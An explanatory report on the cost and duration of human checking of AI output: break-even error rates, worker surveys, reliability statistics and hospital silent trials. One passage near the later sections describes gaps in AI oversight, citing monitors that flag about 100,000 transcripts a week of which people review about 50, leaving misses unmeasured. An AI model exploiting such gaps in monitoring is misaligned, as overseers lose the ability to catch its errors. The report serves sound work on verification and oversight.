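# Double-checking AI during shadow deployment: what it costs, how long it lasts and why it stops

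## What double-checking an AI system involves and what it costs

Organizations that hand a task to an AI system usually keep people checking its work for a time. These people may do the same task in parallel and compare results, or read each result before anyone acts on it. Checking stops individual errors from doing harm and builds a record of how often the system goes wrong. Some organizations set an exit rule, a condition the system must meet before they reduce or end the checking. Others have no set condition for stopping.

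An executive assistant who drafts itineraries and briefings with AI tools has caught enough problems that she now sets aside time to check each draft thoroughly for inaccuracies and biases. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, describes her in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article that the Kansas Press Association republished.

### Ways of checking

Someone who plans trips for travellers could keep planning every trip herself while an AI plans the same trips and a colleague compares the two plans afterwards. The traveller receives only her plan. This is shadow deployment, which means running an AI system on real cases while its output has no effect, so that the organization can compare it with what people decide. In medicine this is called a silent trial, in which the system runs on live patients but the treating clinicians do not see its output. Banks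 and accountants use the term parallel run for operating an old and a new system on the same cases.

She does something closer to full review, in which a person checks every AI output before it takes effect. She could instead let the itineraries go straight to the travellers and check one in ten later. That would be sample review, in which a person checks only some outputs, chosen at random or by risk, often after they have taken effect.

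Two questions sort these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Does the AI output take effect? | Does the checker see it before judging? |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow deployment (silent trial, parallel run) | No | No, provided the organization keeps the two sides apart |
| Full review | Yes, once a person has passed it | Usually yes |
| Sample review | Yes, often before the check | Usually yes, though a checker can redo the case blind |

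Who bears the risk of an error in the meantime depends on whether the AI's output takes effect, and how much the comparison is worth as evidence depends on whether the checker sees that output before doing her own work. Suppose the AI's itinerary misses a change of terminal. A human assistant who looks up the flight from scratch has a fair chance of finding the change, but one who starts by reading the finished-looking itinerary sees no sign that anything is missing. She approves it, and her approval goes into the record as a case in which human and machine agreed.

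Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it, or to miss what the machine misses. A related problem is habituation, in which a checker pays less attention after a long run of outputs that needed no correction. Either one makes checkers agree with the AI more often, even if the AI has not improved. *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay in Breakthrough Journal, describes how automation has "quietly replaced" a manager's independent judgment, and adds that a user who doesn't know what a good output looks like cannot judge a bad one.

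A clean comparison needs a person to do the same work without seeing the AI's answer. That person can also make mistakes, so when the two answers differ, a third person or the eventual outcome has to settle which was right. If the person and the AI make the same mistake, the comparison won't reveal it. But the AI did not cause the person's mistake, and the organization can study the human error rate separately.

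Sample review is also weaker when the sample comes from one long document. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models a checker who can verify only a fixed number of claims. As the document gets longer, a pass becomes weaker evidence that the whole document is accurate, and that evidence is especially fragile when errors are sparse. Someone who confirms three facts in a two-page briefing learns much more about it than someone who confirms three facts in a forty-page one.

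### Where the money goes

The most visible cost is duplicated labour. In shadow deployment people still do the whole job, so the AI saves nothing and adds its own running cost. Reviewing the AI's work often takes less staff time than doing the job, because reading is faster than writing, but Feigh argues that verifying is a different kind of task from creating, and no simpler. Someone writing a briefing generally knows when it is done, but someone checking one has no obvious place to stop, because they do not know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what form it would take.

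Full review also adds delay, because every output waits for a person. If a patient or a customer is waiting too, the delay can matter more than the reviewer's time. Any error found has to be repaired and checked again, and Feigh cites research in which people became less likely to fix a mistake as the work of fixing it grew. In what follows, "checking cost" means the time, pay and delay involved in checking one output. It excludes correction because the work of correcting shrinks as the AI improves, while checking cost stays the same.

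Running two systems is expensive because it requires two sets of licences and data feeds, and staff who can maintain both. Shadow deployment also delays the benefits of the new system. If a reliable system would save an office ten hours a week, six months of shadow deployment forgoes about 260 hours of savings. If it would catch illnesses that doctors miss, some patients go undiagnosed during the wait.

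The cost of a check can also change over time. Good checkers are scarce. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, summarizes an economic model by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu in which AI makes work cheap to produce while human capacity to verify it stays limited. People learn to verify through experience, and AI is taking over the entry-level work that used to provide it. *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (Tate and Yang, 2026) describes how this could go wrong in a single firm. Expert reviewers resign, and the more junior colleagues who replace them trust the AI more and sign off faster, so the recorded cost of checking falls.

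### The break-even error rate

A formula shows when a check is worth its cost. Let *p* be the share of AI outputs that contain an error, *L* the loss from an uncaught error, *c* the cost of checking one output, and *d* the detection rate, meaning the share of errors that the checker catches.

Without a check, each output carries an expected loss of *pL*. With a check, the organization pays *c* every time and still loses *p*(1 − *d*)*L* on the errors that slip past. Checking is the cheaper course when

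*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* < *pL*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *d*)*L* from both sides leaves *c* < *pdL*: the cost of the check has to be smaller than the loss it prevents on average. Solving for *p* gives the break-even error rate, below which checking an output costs more than the losses it prevents:

***p\* = c / (dL)***

If a check takes six minutes from someone who costs $50 an hour, it costs $5. If the checker catches 80% of errors and an uncaught error costs $500, the check breaks even when the error rate is *p\** = 5 / (0.8 × 500) = 1.25%, or one output in 80.

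Checking 10,000 outputs costs $50,000. If the AI errs 2% of the time, the checkers catch 160 of 200 errors and prevent $80,000 of losses. If it errs 1% of the time, they catch 80 of 100 and prevent $40,000, so the organization loses $10,000 by checking. Whether checking is worthwhile depends heavily on *L*, the loss from an uncaught error. If a check still costs $5 but an uncaught error costs $50,000, the break-even rate drops to one error in 8,000 outputs, so it can make sense to keep checking a very good system when a mistake would be disastrous. It can also make sense to check only the riskier outputs.

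Correction costs raise the break-even rate slightly. If fixing a caught error costs $100, catching it saves only $400, and the rate rises to about 1.56%.

Who bears the loss has a larger effect on the break-even error rate. Suppose the organization pays only half of the $500 because customers or another department absorb the rest. Its own break-even rate is then 5 / (0.8 × 250) = 2.5%, double the earlier figure. If the error rate is between 1.25% and 2.5%, ending the check saves the organization money but increases the total cost to everyone. *AI Debt*, an article on the hidden costs of generative AI, describes such a split, in which one person saves time with AI and someone else frequently has to validate the result.

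The formula requires values for *p* and *d*, and in practice an organization has to learn both. Suppose the true error rate is 2%. Checkers who catch 80% of errors will flag 1.6% of outputs. If their attention slips after some months of mostly good output and they catch only 40%, they will flag 0.8%. A manager who reads that figure as the AI's error rate will see that it is below the break-even point of 1.25% and may end the check, although the AI is no better than before. At a 40% detection rate, the break-even point rises to 2.5%, so the check is in fact no longer worth $5, though it would be if the checkers still caught 80% of errors.

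People are probably also less likely to catch an AI's mistakes as the work gets harder. Feigh cites a study in which AI reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) followed students and academic staff through three rounds of mathematical problems and found that on harder problems they were less confident that they could prove an answer right. This study is weak evidence because it had only 21 to 36 volunteers in each round and no control group.

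The formula also omits the value of what people learn from checking. A check that costs more than it saves on current output may still be worth doing if it helps establish that the system is safe to run unchecked. How many such checks that takes is a separate statistical question.

### What workers report

Most of the published figures come from companies with a commercial interest in workplace software. Academics from several universities helped write *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), but its publisher, Glean, sells a workplace AI platform. Workday (2026), which sells human-resources software, commissioned a survey from Hanover Research. Sage, which sells accounting software, sponsored a survey by the research firm IDC, reported in TechFinitive's *Sage study shows finance teams lose 13 hours a week*. Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours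 a week* (2026) reports Zapier's survey. Tech.co, which reviews business software and can earn commission on it, ran its own survey of small firms.

| Survey | Who answered | What the time covers | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinds and colleagues | 6,000 full-time digital workers in the US, UK and Australia, December 2025 to January 2026 | Feeding the AI context, supervising outputs, debugging, cleanup | 6.4 hours a week, against 11 hours saved |
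| Workday | 3,200 full-time employees of organizations with revenue of at least $100 million, November 2025 | Correcting, clarifying or rewriting poor output | About 37% of the time saved |
| Sage, in TechFinitive | 2,275 senior finance decision-makers and influencers, February 2026 | Reconstructing, validating and defending outputs | Nearly 13 hours a week |
| Zapier, in Tech Newsday | More than 1,100 US enterprise AI users | Fixing AI mistakes | More than half a workday a week |
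| Tech.co | 300 owners and chief executives of small and medium businesses | Reviewing, editing or fact-checking | About 16 minutes per hour of AI use |

These numbers measure different things, and hardly any of them isolate checking. The Glean survey comes closest because it splits the total. Workers spent 2.2 of the 6.4 hours supervising outputs, 2.3 feeding the AI context, 1.7 debugging and 0.2 on the rest. Counting all 6.4 hours as checking therefore overstates the time it takes nearly threefold. The full 6.4 hours equal 58% of the 11 hours saved, while supervising alone equals 20%.

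Workday's 37% has a similar problem. Quartz's *AI mistakes limit time savings* quotes the company's wording, which mentions correcting and rewriting but not verification. Axios' *Sure, AI is speeding up work* (2026) includes verifying output in the same 37%. If the narrower wording is accurate, the figure covers only correction, and we could infer almost nothing about *c* from it.

Tech.co wrongly presents its 26% figure as a share of the time AI saves. The survey asked how long respondents spend on review for every hour they use AI. Sixteen minutes of review would take up 9% of the saving if an hour with the AI saved three hours of work, but 53% if it saved half an hour. The site also found that firms which spent under five minutes per hour on review reported the smallest time savings. This may suggest that skimping on review doesn't save time, but firms that get more out of AI may simply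 have more reason to check it.

Sage's *Finance Leaders say AI ROI is being eroded by trust gaps* (2026) gives the highest figure, reporting that 26% of finance leaders see their expected productivity gains consumed by explaining outputs to stakeholders. The wording probably explains part of this, because "defending" an output to an auditor or a board is a cost of using AI in finance that would exist even if the output were perfect. According to the method note in *Finance leaders demand AI transparency* (2026), IDC interviewed people by phone at companies with 20 to 1,999 employees, so large banks are absent. Nearly three quarters of respondents said they would reject a tool that could not explain its answers even if it claimed 99% accuracy. A 1% error rate would fall below break-even in the $500 example above, so these respondents want something from a check besides a low error rate.

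For *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), the U.S. Census Bureau asked people who had used AI at work in the past week how many additional hours they would have needed without it. A quarter answered less than one hour, and 31% answered one to two. Because of how the question was worded, these answers should already subtract the time spent checking. The survey covers all kinds of workers, while Glean's sample leans towards senior people and technology firms, so the two results don't directly conflict. Still, the 11-hour figure seems to reflect enthusiastic AI users.

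Estimates of how many people check AI output depend on the survey question. Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster* reports that 99% of 1,000 UK decision-makers surveyed for the vendor UnlikelyAI said they spend at least some time each week checking AI outputs. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025, and about 75% of those who answered the question said they check at least some of the time. Yet *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. These findings are compatible because the same person can check some outputs and skip others. A more telling figure may be the 39% of workers who, according to Hinds and colleagues, sometimes deliver AI-assisted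 work that they have not fully checked. The share is 28% in professional services, 32% in healthcare and 42% in construction.

### The "verification burden" and the evidence from timed work

The term "verification burden", meaning the time and effort that checking takes, spread quickly in November 2026 through an article by Feigh. The Conversation published the article first, and the Kansas Reflector and the Kansas Press Association republished it. Feigh links the term to a paper in the 2026 proceedings of the International Conference on Information Systems. She describes the burden as the cognitive effort of regaining authority over partly delegated work while keeping responsibility for the result. She says the engineer David Woods described this predicament in 1985. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing (2026)* also uses the term, defining it as the workload, time, cognitive intensity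 and coordination that managing verification requires, with healthcare as its main case.

Feigh notes that economists have found real gains from generative AI in office work, and she states that the research does not establish a universal verification "tax". Her argument had changed by the time it reached Wilkins (2026), whose *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* claims that errors erase any productivity gains.

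Her evidence on time comes from a randomized trial with experienced software developers, which METR, an organization that evaluates AI, published in July 2025. METR randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI tools. Developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the 19% is a poor guide to how much time a developer would lose or gain now. The figure also doesn't show how long checking takes, because it covers the whole task, including prompting, waiting and repair.

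The gap between estimated and measured time savings has probably held up better, and it bears on every survey in the table. If skilled people can be wrong about whether they saved or lost time, a self-reported 11 hours saved or 2.2 hours spent supervising deserves wide error bars. Paul Leonardi, a co-author of the Glean study, told the Miami Herald in *AI is cutting hours of office work* that most people do not realize how much time they spend working on the tools to get the savings they claim. Kelley and colleagues add that researchers have done little work on how people check AI results in ordinary settings. For most occupations, an organization would therefore still have to measure *c* itself.

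### Review as part of the price of automation

The break-even formula treats checking as an optional extra on a system already in use. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, build it into the decision to use the system at all. In their model a person needs one paid hour for a task, at wage *w*. The AI method needs some computing power plus *v* paid hours of human "review and expected correction" for each acceptable result. A firm gives the task to the AI when

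compute cost + *wv* ≤ *w*

or, rearranged, when the compute cost is no more than (1 − *v*)*w*. With a wage of $50 and a quarter of an hour of review and correction, automation pays as long as the computing costs no more than $37.50. With 54 minutes of review the ceiling falls to $5. Once *v* reaches a full hour, no positive price of computing is low enough. Cheaper AI does not help at that point, and only less review or less correction can.

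The condition leaves out the fixed cost of installing the system, which Esposito and Zhang say the later savings would also have to cover. It also assumes that both methods deliver the same accepted output, so the review always works. In a real firm, *v* can fall because the AI makes fewer mistakes, which reduces correction and may justify a lighter review, or because the reviewers check less carefully. The accounts show the same saving in hours either way, and the losses from careless review arrive later, if they reach the firm at all.

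## How many checked cases it takes to show that a system is reliable

The number of error-free outputs needed to show that an AI system is reliable depends on the error rate the organization wants to rule out. A system that errs once in a thousand outputs will usually produce 200 in a row without an error, but a system that errs once in a hundred would also do so about 13% of the time. Checking 200 outputs and finding no errors therefore doesn't confidently rule out the higher error rate.

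### The rule of three

Call the error rate *p*, and assume for now that every output has the same chance of being wrong, that errors strike independently and that the checker never misses one. The chance that *n* outputs in a row are all correct is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The error bound is the highest error rate still consistent, at a stated confidence, with what the checks have found. At 95% confidence it is the rate at which a clean run of this length would happen only 5% of the time:

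(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

***p* ≈ 3/*n***

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented the rule of three to surgeons who were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. The paper credits the formula to Hanley and restricts it to samples above 30. For smaller samples, the exact equation is more accurate. It gives an upper bound of 26% on the error rate after ten clean checks.

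Showing that a system errs less than once in 1,000 outputs takes about 3,000 checks that find no errors. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours, or three months of full-time work for one person. If one error turns up, the number of checks needed rises to about 4,750 (790 hours), and with two errors it rises to about 6,300 (1,050 hours). Even a system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the allowed rate, has a 78% chance of producing at least one error in 3,000 checks.

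AI practitioners often assemble just 10 to 50 test cases, according to Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. Fifty cases with no failures give an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate, and the first 100 patients in Utah's prescribing pilot would give about 3% if every prescription were right. Small samples are good at exposing systems that fail often. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure when a quarter of the audited work would fail. If one item in 1,000 would fail, the chance is 1.7%.

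Open-ended systems raise a further problem because they can fail in ways the developer has not yet seen and so cannot fix. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. They drew repeatedly from about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. Their method needed 3,045 checked sessions on average to bring that chance below 10%. It needed so many because there are hundreds of ways to fail, and new ones keep appearing long after the common ones have been found.

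### Stopping on evidence instead of on a date

Someone who plans 3,000 checks, finds an error and extends the run to 4,750 has changed the test after seeing the result. If the true error rate is exactly 0.1%, the original plan would pass the system 5% of the time. A plan that allows an extension after a first error and another after a second would pass it about 9% of the time. Each extension gives the system another chance to pass by luck, and Zhou and colleagues point out that a tester who keeps checking an ordinary significance test as results come in is certain to get a false positive eventually.

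*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a test that lets the tester look at the results after every case. The tester chooses an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, then tracks the probability of the results so far at the acceptable rate divided by their probability at the unacceptable rate. This ratio starts at 1. With rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, each correct output multiplies it by 0.999/0.995, or about 1.004, and each error multiplies it by 0.001/0.005, or one fifth.

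There are two ways to be wrong, by passing a bad system or failing a good one. With both risks set at 5%, the tester accepts the system when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19, and otherwise checks another case. If no errors appear, acceptance comes when

*n* ≥ ln 19 / ln(0.999/0.995) = 733.9

which means 734 clean checks, or about 122 hours. A single error adds roughly 400 more. Two errors within the first 70 checks end the test with a rejection.

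By the rule of three, the 734 clean checks put an upper bound of about 0.4% on the error rate. This rules out an error rate of 0.5% but does not show that the rate is below 0.1%. Ruling out 0.1% would mean testing it against a lower rate, and testing it against 0.02% takes about 3,700 clean checks.

Wald's sequential test needs around 1,100 checks on average when the true error rate is 0.1%, whereas a fixed-size test with the same two risks needs about 1,830 and allows four errors. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same power needs fewer observations on average at either of the two rates. Zhou and colleagues build on Wald's ratio for AI audits that choose their cases as they go, and these audits sometimes reach a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. So few observations can reveal a large shortfall, but 20 random checks without an error still leave an upper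 bound of 14% on the error rate.

### Checkers who miss errors, and answers that are wrong

Suppose the checker catches four in five of the AI's errors, a detection rate *d* of 0.8. If the AI errs at rate *p*, the checker catches errors at rate *dp*, so the clean run has to be 3/(*dp*) checks long. For a target error rate of 0.1%, this raises the number of checks needed from 3,000 to about 3,750.

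False alarms do more damage. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give a formula for certifying a failure rate with an imperfect judge. If *f* is the share of correct outputs that the judge wrongly flags, a limit of *p* on true errors becomes a limit on flags of

*f* + (*d* − *f*)*p*

With *d* = 0.8, *f* = 1% and *p* = 0.1%, the limit is 1.079%. Checkers would flag 1% of even a flawless AI's outputs, so the test has to distinguish a flag rate of 1% from one of 1.079%. A flawless AI would need about 46,000 checks to have a 50% chance of passing. Having a second person settle each flag solves this by bringing *f* close to zero.

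The organization also has to know the detection rate, *d*. Ordinary cases contain too few errors to measure it well, because at an error rate of 0.1%, 1,000 cases contain one error on average. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends mixing known-bad outputs into the cases being checked and counting how many the overseers catch. If they catch 40 of 50, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as two thirds, so a cautious tester would plan for 4,500 checks instead of 3,750.

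Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks. If checkers never notice a certain kind of error, *d* is zero for that kind and no number of checks will reveal it. Adding a second checker helps less than multiplying the two checkers' miss rates suggests. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why separately written programs fail together more often than chance would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, and one program's failure is a sign that the input is hard. The same reasoning applies to two people who read the same difficult contract.

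Shadow deployment compares the AI's answers with a person's, which may also be wrong. Suppose the person gets 2% of cases wrong and the AI gets 0.1% wrong, and they never err on the same case. Over 3,000 cases they will disagree 63 times, and 60 of those disagreements will be the person's mistakes. An organization that counts every disagreement as an AI error will record an error rate of 2.1%, about twenty times the true rate.

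Epidemiologists correct for imperfect tests with a method that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) traces to Rogan and Gladen (1978) and extends to AI judges. The method subtracts the false-alarm rate *f* from the observed flag rate and divides the result by *d* − *f*. If 1.8% of outputs are flagged, with *d* and *f* as above, the estimated error rate is (1.8 − 1)/(80 − 1), or about 1%. The correction requires good values for both rates, which people have to supply.

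An AI judge can save only a limited amount of human work. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 pairings of a model with an AI judge. Only six pairings needed fewer human labels than plain random checking on a benchmark of text questions, and none did on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. Li and colleagues reduced the number of human labels from 3,045 to 896 by combining an AI labeller with random human audits, but they had to run nearly three times as many sessions.

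### Which cases the checks cover

People with limited time tend to check the outputs that look doubtful or that the AI marks as uncertain. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but they learn almost nothing about the overall error rate. Suppose an AI flags 500 of 10,000 outputs, and people check all 500 and find 20 errors. The other 9,500 are unchecked, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 95.2%. If a checker then draws 300 of the unflagged outputs at random and all are correct, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the error rate among unflagged outputs, and about 1.15% overall.

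Choi and colleagues warn that checking mostly low-confidence outputs under-represents the errors a model makes confidently. Even badly calibrated confidence scores are still useful for sorting outputs into groups, as long as reviewers sample at random within every group and weight each group's results by its size. Li and colleagues' method requires, at minimum, that every true failure have some chance of a human audit. In simulations, the method in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) kept its guarantees even when the AI judges shared most of their mistakes, because the guarantees came from randomized human audits rather than the judges.

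Actual practice can fall far short of this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, of which people review about 50. Because all 50 were flagged, reviewing them can show whether the flags are accurate but not how much the monitors miss.

Random sampling picks up few rare cases. If one case in 100 involves a child, 3,000 random checks will include about 30 children, and 30 clean results bound the error rate for children at about 10%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take 300,000 random checks. Selecting 3,000 children's cases takes far fewer checks, but the organization has to think of testing children as a group. Zhou and colleagues stress that finding a weak subgroup proves a system isn't robust, but passing a targeted test doesn't prove that it is robust unless the tester's search would have found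 a weak subgroup if one existed.

### Clusters and updates

The rule of three assumes that checks are independent. Suppose an organization checks 3,000 invoices, 30 from each of 100 suppliers, and the AI misreads either all of a supplier's invoices or none, depending on the layout. The organization has then tested only 100 layouts, so its bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. Usually the dependence is partial, and a standard approximation is to divide the number of checks by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the cluster size and *r* is the correlation between errors in the same cluster. With *r* = 0.1, the 3,000 invoices are equivalent to about 770 independent ones, and the bound is about 0.4%.

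Updates are harder to deal with because the earlier checks were done on the old model, and the new one may fail where the old one did not, even if it is better overall. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same difficulty in ordinary bug fixes, since a fix can introduce a new fault and there is no upper limit on the harm it might do. The only way they could see to gain confidence was to run the software for a long time without a failure from the fix. Li and colleagues note that past cases carry no information about future ones if the error rate can change arbitrarily from one case to the next.

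An office that checks 50 outputs a week needs 60 weeks to check 3,000. If the vendor replaces the model every six months and the count restarts each time, the office never gets past 1,300 checks, and its upper bound on the error rate never falls below 0.23%. The office can save some work by rerunning the old cases on the new model and checking only the answers that differ. This works well for form fields but badly for free text, where nearly every answer differs in wording. The method also assumes that the old cases still resemble the current ones.

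### Why proof gets more expensive as the system improves

When errors are rare, checking prevents very little loss, but showing that they are rare takes a long run of checked cases. The table uses the figures from the break-even example: a $5 check, a detection rate of 0.8 and a $500 loss from each uncaught error.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Cost of checking | Expected losses prevented if the true rate is at the limit |
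|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 375 | $1,875 | $1,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,750 | $18,750 | $1,500 |
| 0.01% | 37,500 | $187,500 | $1,500 |

The last column is the same in every row because the required run is just long enough for a system at the limit to produce three detectable errors on average. A better system produces fewer, so the checks recover even less. An organization that judges each check by the errors it catches will stop, justifiably by that measure, long before it has shown an error rate of 0.1%.

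Safety-critical software must be so reliable that proving it by testing takes impossibly long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and can be tested very fast. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the wait drops to 16 days. Much office AI can also be run quickly, since computers can process thousands of old cases overnight. But as Butler and Finelli point out, someone must also decide whether each answer is right. If that takes ten minutes per answer, showing an error rate below one in a million takes 500,000 hours.

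Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. In their data from debugging a command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Testers find the frequent faults first, so later fixes remove rarer ones and improve reliability less.

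### When stopping before proof makes sense

A 95% bound is a convention, and an organization can use more information than that when deciding how much to check. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such bounds can backfire when people use them to make decisions, and that it is better to use all the available information. The relevant quantity is the value of further information, which is how much the organization expects to save because more checks might change its decision.

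Suppose a manager expects 10,000 more outputs, with the same costs as in the table. Based on earlier trials, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the error rate is 0.2% and a 10% chance that it is 3%.

| | True rate 0.2% | True rate 3% | Average, weighted 90 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop checking | $10,000 | $150,000 | $24,000 |
| Keep full review | $52,000 | $80,000 | $54,800 |

On these figures she should stop. But there is a 10% chance that stopping is a $70,000 mistake, so knowing the true rate would be worth up to $7,000 to her. Another 200 checks cost $1,000. If she goes back to full review whenever three or more of them are flagged, she will catch the bad system about 86% of the time and hardly ever misjudge the good one. The expected saving is about $5,900, so the checks are well worth their cost.

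If she finds no errors in the 200 cases, the chance that the error rate is 3% falls to about 0.1%. Knowing the rate for certain would then be worth about $80, the cost of 16 checks, so she should stop. Her upper bound on the error rate, allowing for missed errors, is still 1.9%, so she stops without having proved that the rate is below the break-even rate of 1.25%.

That conclusion depends heavily on her starting beliefs. If she had thought a rate of 1.9% plausible, she would have had reason to continue. Littlewood and Strigini insist that strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation, and a vendor's accuracy claim hardly provides one.

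The value of checking also depends on how many outputs are still to come. With only 1,000, certainty would have been worth $700 at the start, and the 200 checks would not have paid for themselves. With a million, certainty would have been worth $700,000.

Stopping checks early is easier to justify when stakes are low, because an organization can tolerate a higher error rate. Showing that a system is below its break-even error rate takes about 3*L*/*c* checks that find no errors, where *L* is the loss from an uncaught error and *c* is the cost of a check. At $5 per check, that is 300 checks when an error costs $500 and 30,000 when it costs $50,000. How reliably people do the same work also matters. Littlewood and Strigini observe that where people fail fairly often, as in some surgery, a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk, so waiting for a nearly perfect one would do harm.

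Reversible errors usually do less harm, and someone usually notices and reports them, so evidence keeps arriving after the checks stop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes letting automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions but keeping human review for irreversible or novel ones. An office that misfiles an email can move it back and resume checking the same afternoon. If a mistake is permanent, or takes years to show, as a missed cancer can, an organization that stops checking too early may not find out until the system has repeated the mistake many times.

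## Silent trials in hospitals

Hospitals use silent trials, the medical form of shadow deployment, to test a model on current patients before clinicians act on its output. At the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto, the silent trial is the second of three stages, after development on old records and before a clinical trial in which the model affects care.

### How a silent trial runs

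The hospital first connects the model to live records, where data can arrive late, out of order or not at all. Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2022), in *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment*, planned a six-month trial in a 42-bed children's intensive care unit of a model that estimates each child's risk of getting worse. Before relying on the live connection, they replay old signals through it and compare the results with those of an existing version of the software. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends locking the model before the trial, since otherwise the results may describe a mixture of versions.

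The hospital also has to hide the output, usually by having a separate research team collect it. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says the output must stay out of the medical record too. Under US rules, the ethics board must decide whether the software counts as a medical device, which would bring more oversight.

Collecting the true outcomes can be harder. If clinicians notice that a child is getting worse and prevent a cardiac arrest, the record shows no arrest, and a correct warning looks like a false alarm. Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore send medical trainees to the bedside. Each trainee, who is not responsible for the child's care during the study, scans a code on the bed and puts the child in a risk category before seeing the model's estimate. The trainee rates the risk again afterwards, which shows how much the estimate changes their judgment.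 With about 200 new patients a month, the trial could cover up to 1,200 children.

The hospital then chooses an alert threshold, the score at which the model would warn someone. A lower threshold raises sensitivity, the share of ill patients the model flags, but reduces specificity, the share of other patients it does not flag. The same threshold can produce very different results in two hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. To catch 60% of cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 out of 100 and another needed 37.

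Finally, the hospital decides whether to go ahead, repair the model and try again, or drop it. An exit rule for this decision could set a minimum sensitivity and a maximum number of alerts per day. A model that passes has not yet helped anyone, because no clinician has acted on its warnings. Finding out whether it improves care takes another trial, in which clinicians can see the warnings.

### A kidney model that failed on live patients

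*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how SickKids tested a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a condition in which urine drains poorly and a kidney swells. Some of these infants need surgery, and others recover without it. To tell them apart, doctors usually repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some infants also have a test that involves radiation, a needle and a catheter. The team hoped that a model could use the first ultrasound images to identify which infants needed surgery.

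The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on old data. AUROC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. At the team's chosen threshold, the model detected 92% of obstructed kidneys and correctly ruled out obstruction in 69% of the others.

The team then ran the model silently on new patients from August to December 2020, and the AUROC fell to 0.50. Sensitivity was 100% and specificity was 0%, which means the model flagged all 523 kidneys, including the 387 with no obstruction. Counting only missed cases would have revealed no errors.

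The team considered three explanations. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side. The original images were also JPEG files, while the new ones were PNGs. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. Saving the new images as JPEGs before the model read them raised the AUROC to 0.85.

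The repaired model's score of 0.85 is weak evidence that it would work on other patients, because the team had used the same patients to find the fault. They retrained the model on the old and new data together and ran a second silent trial on fresh patients, where it reached an AUROC of 0.91. A version without age and side scored 0.92, so including them did not improve the AUROC.

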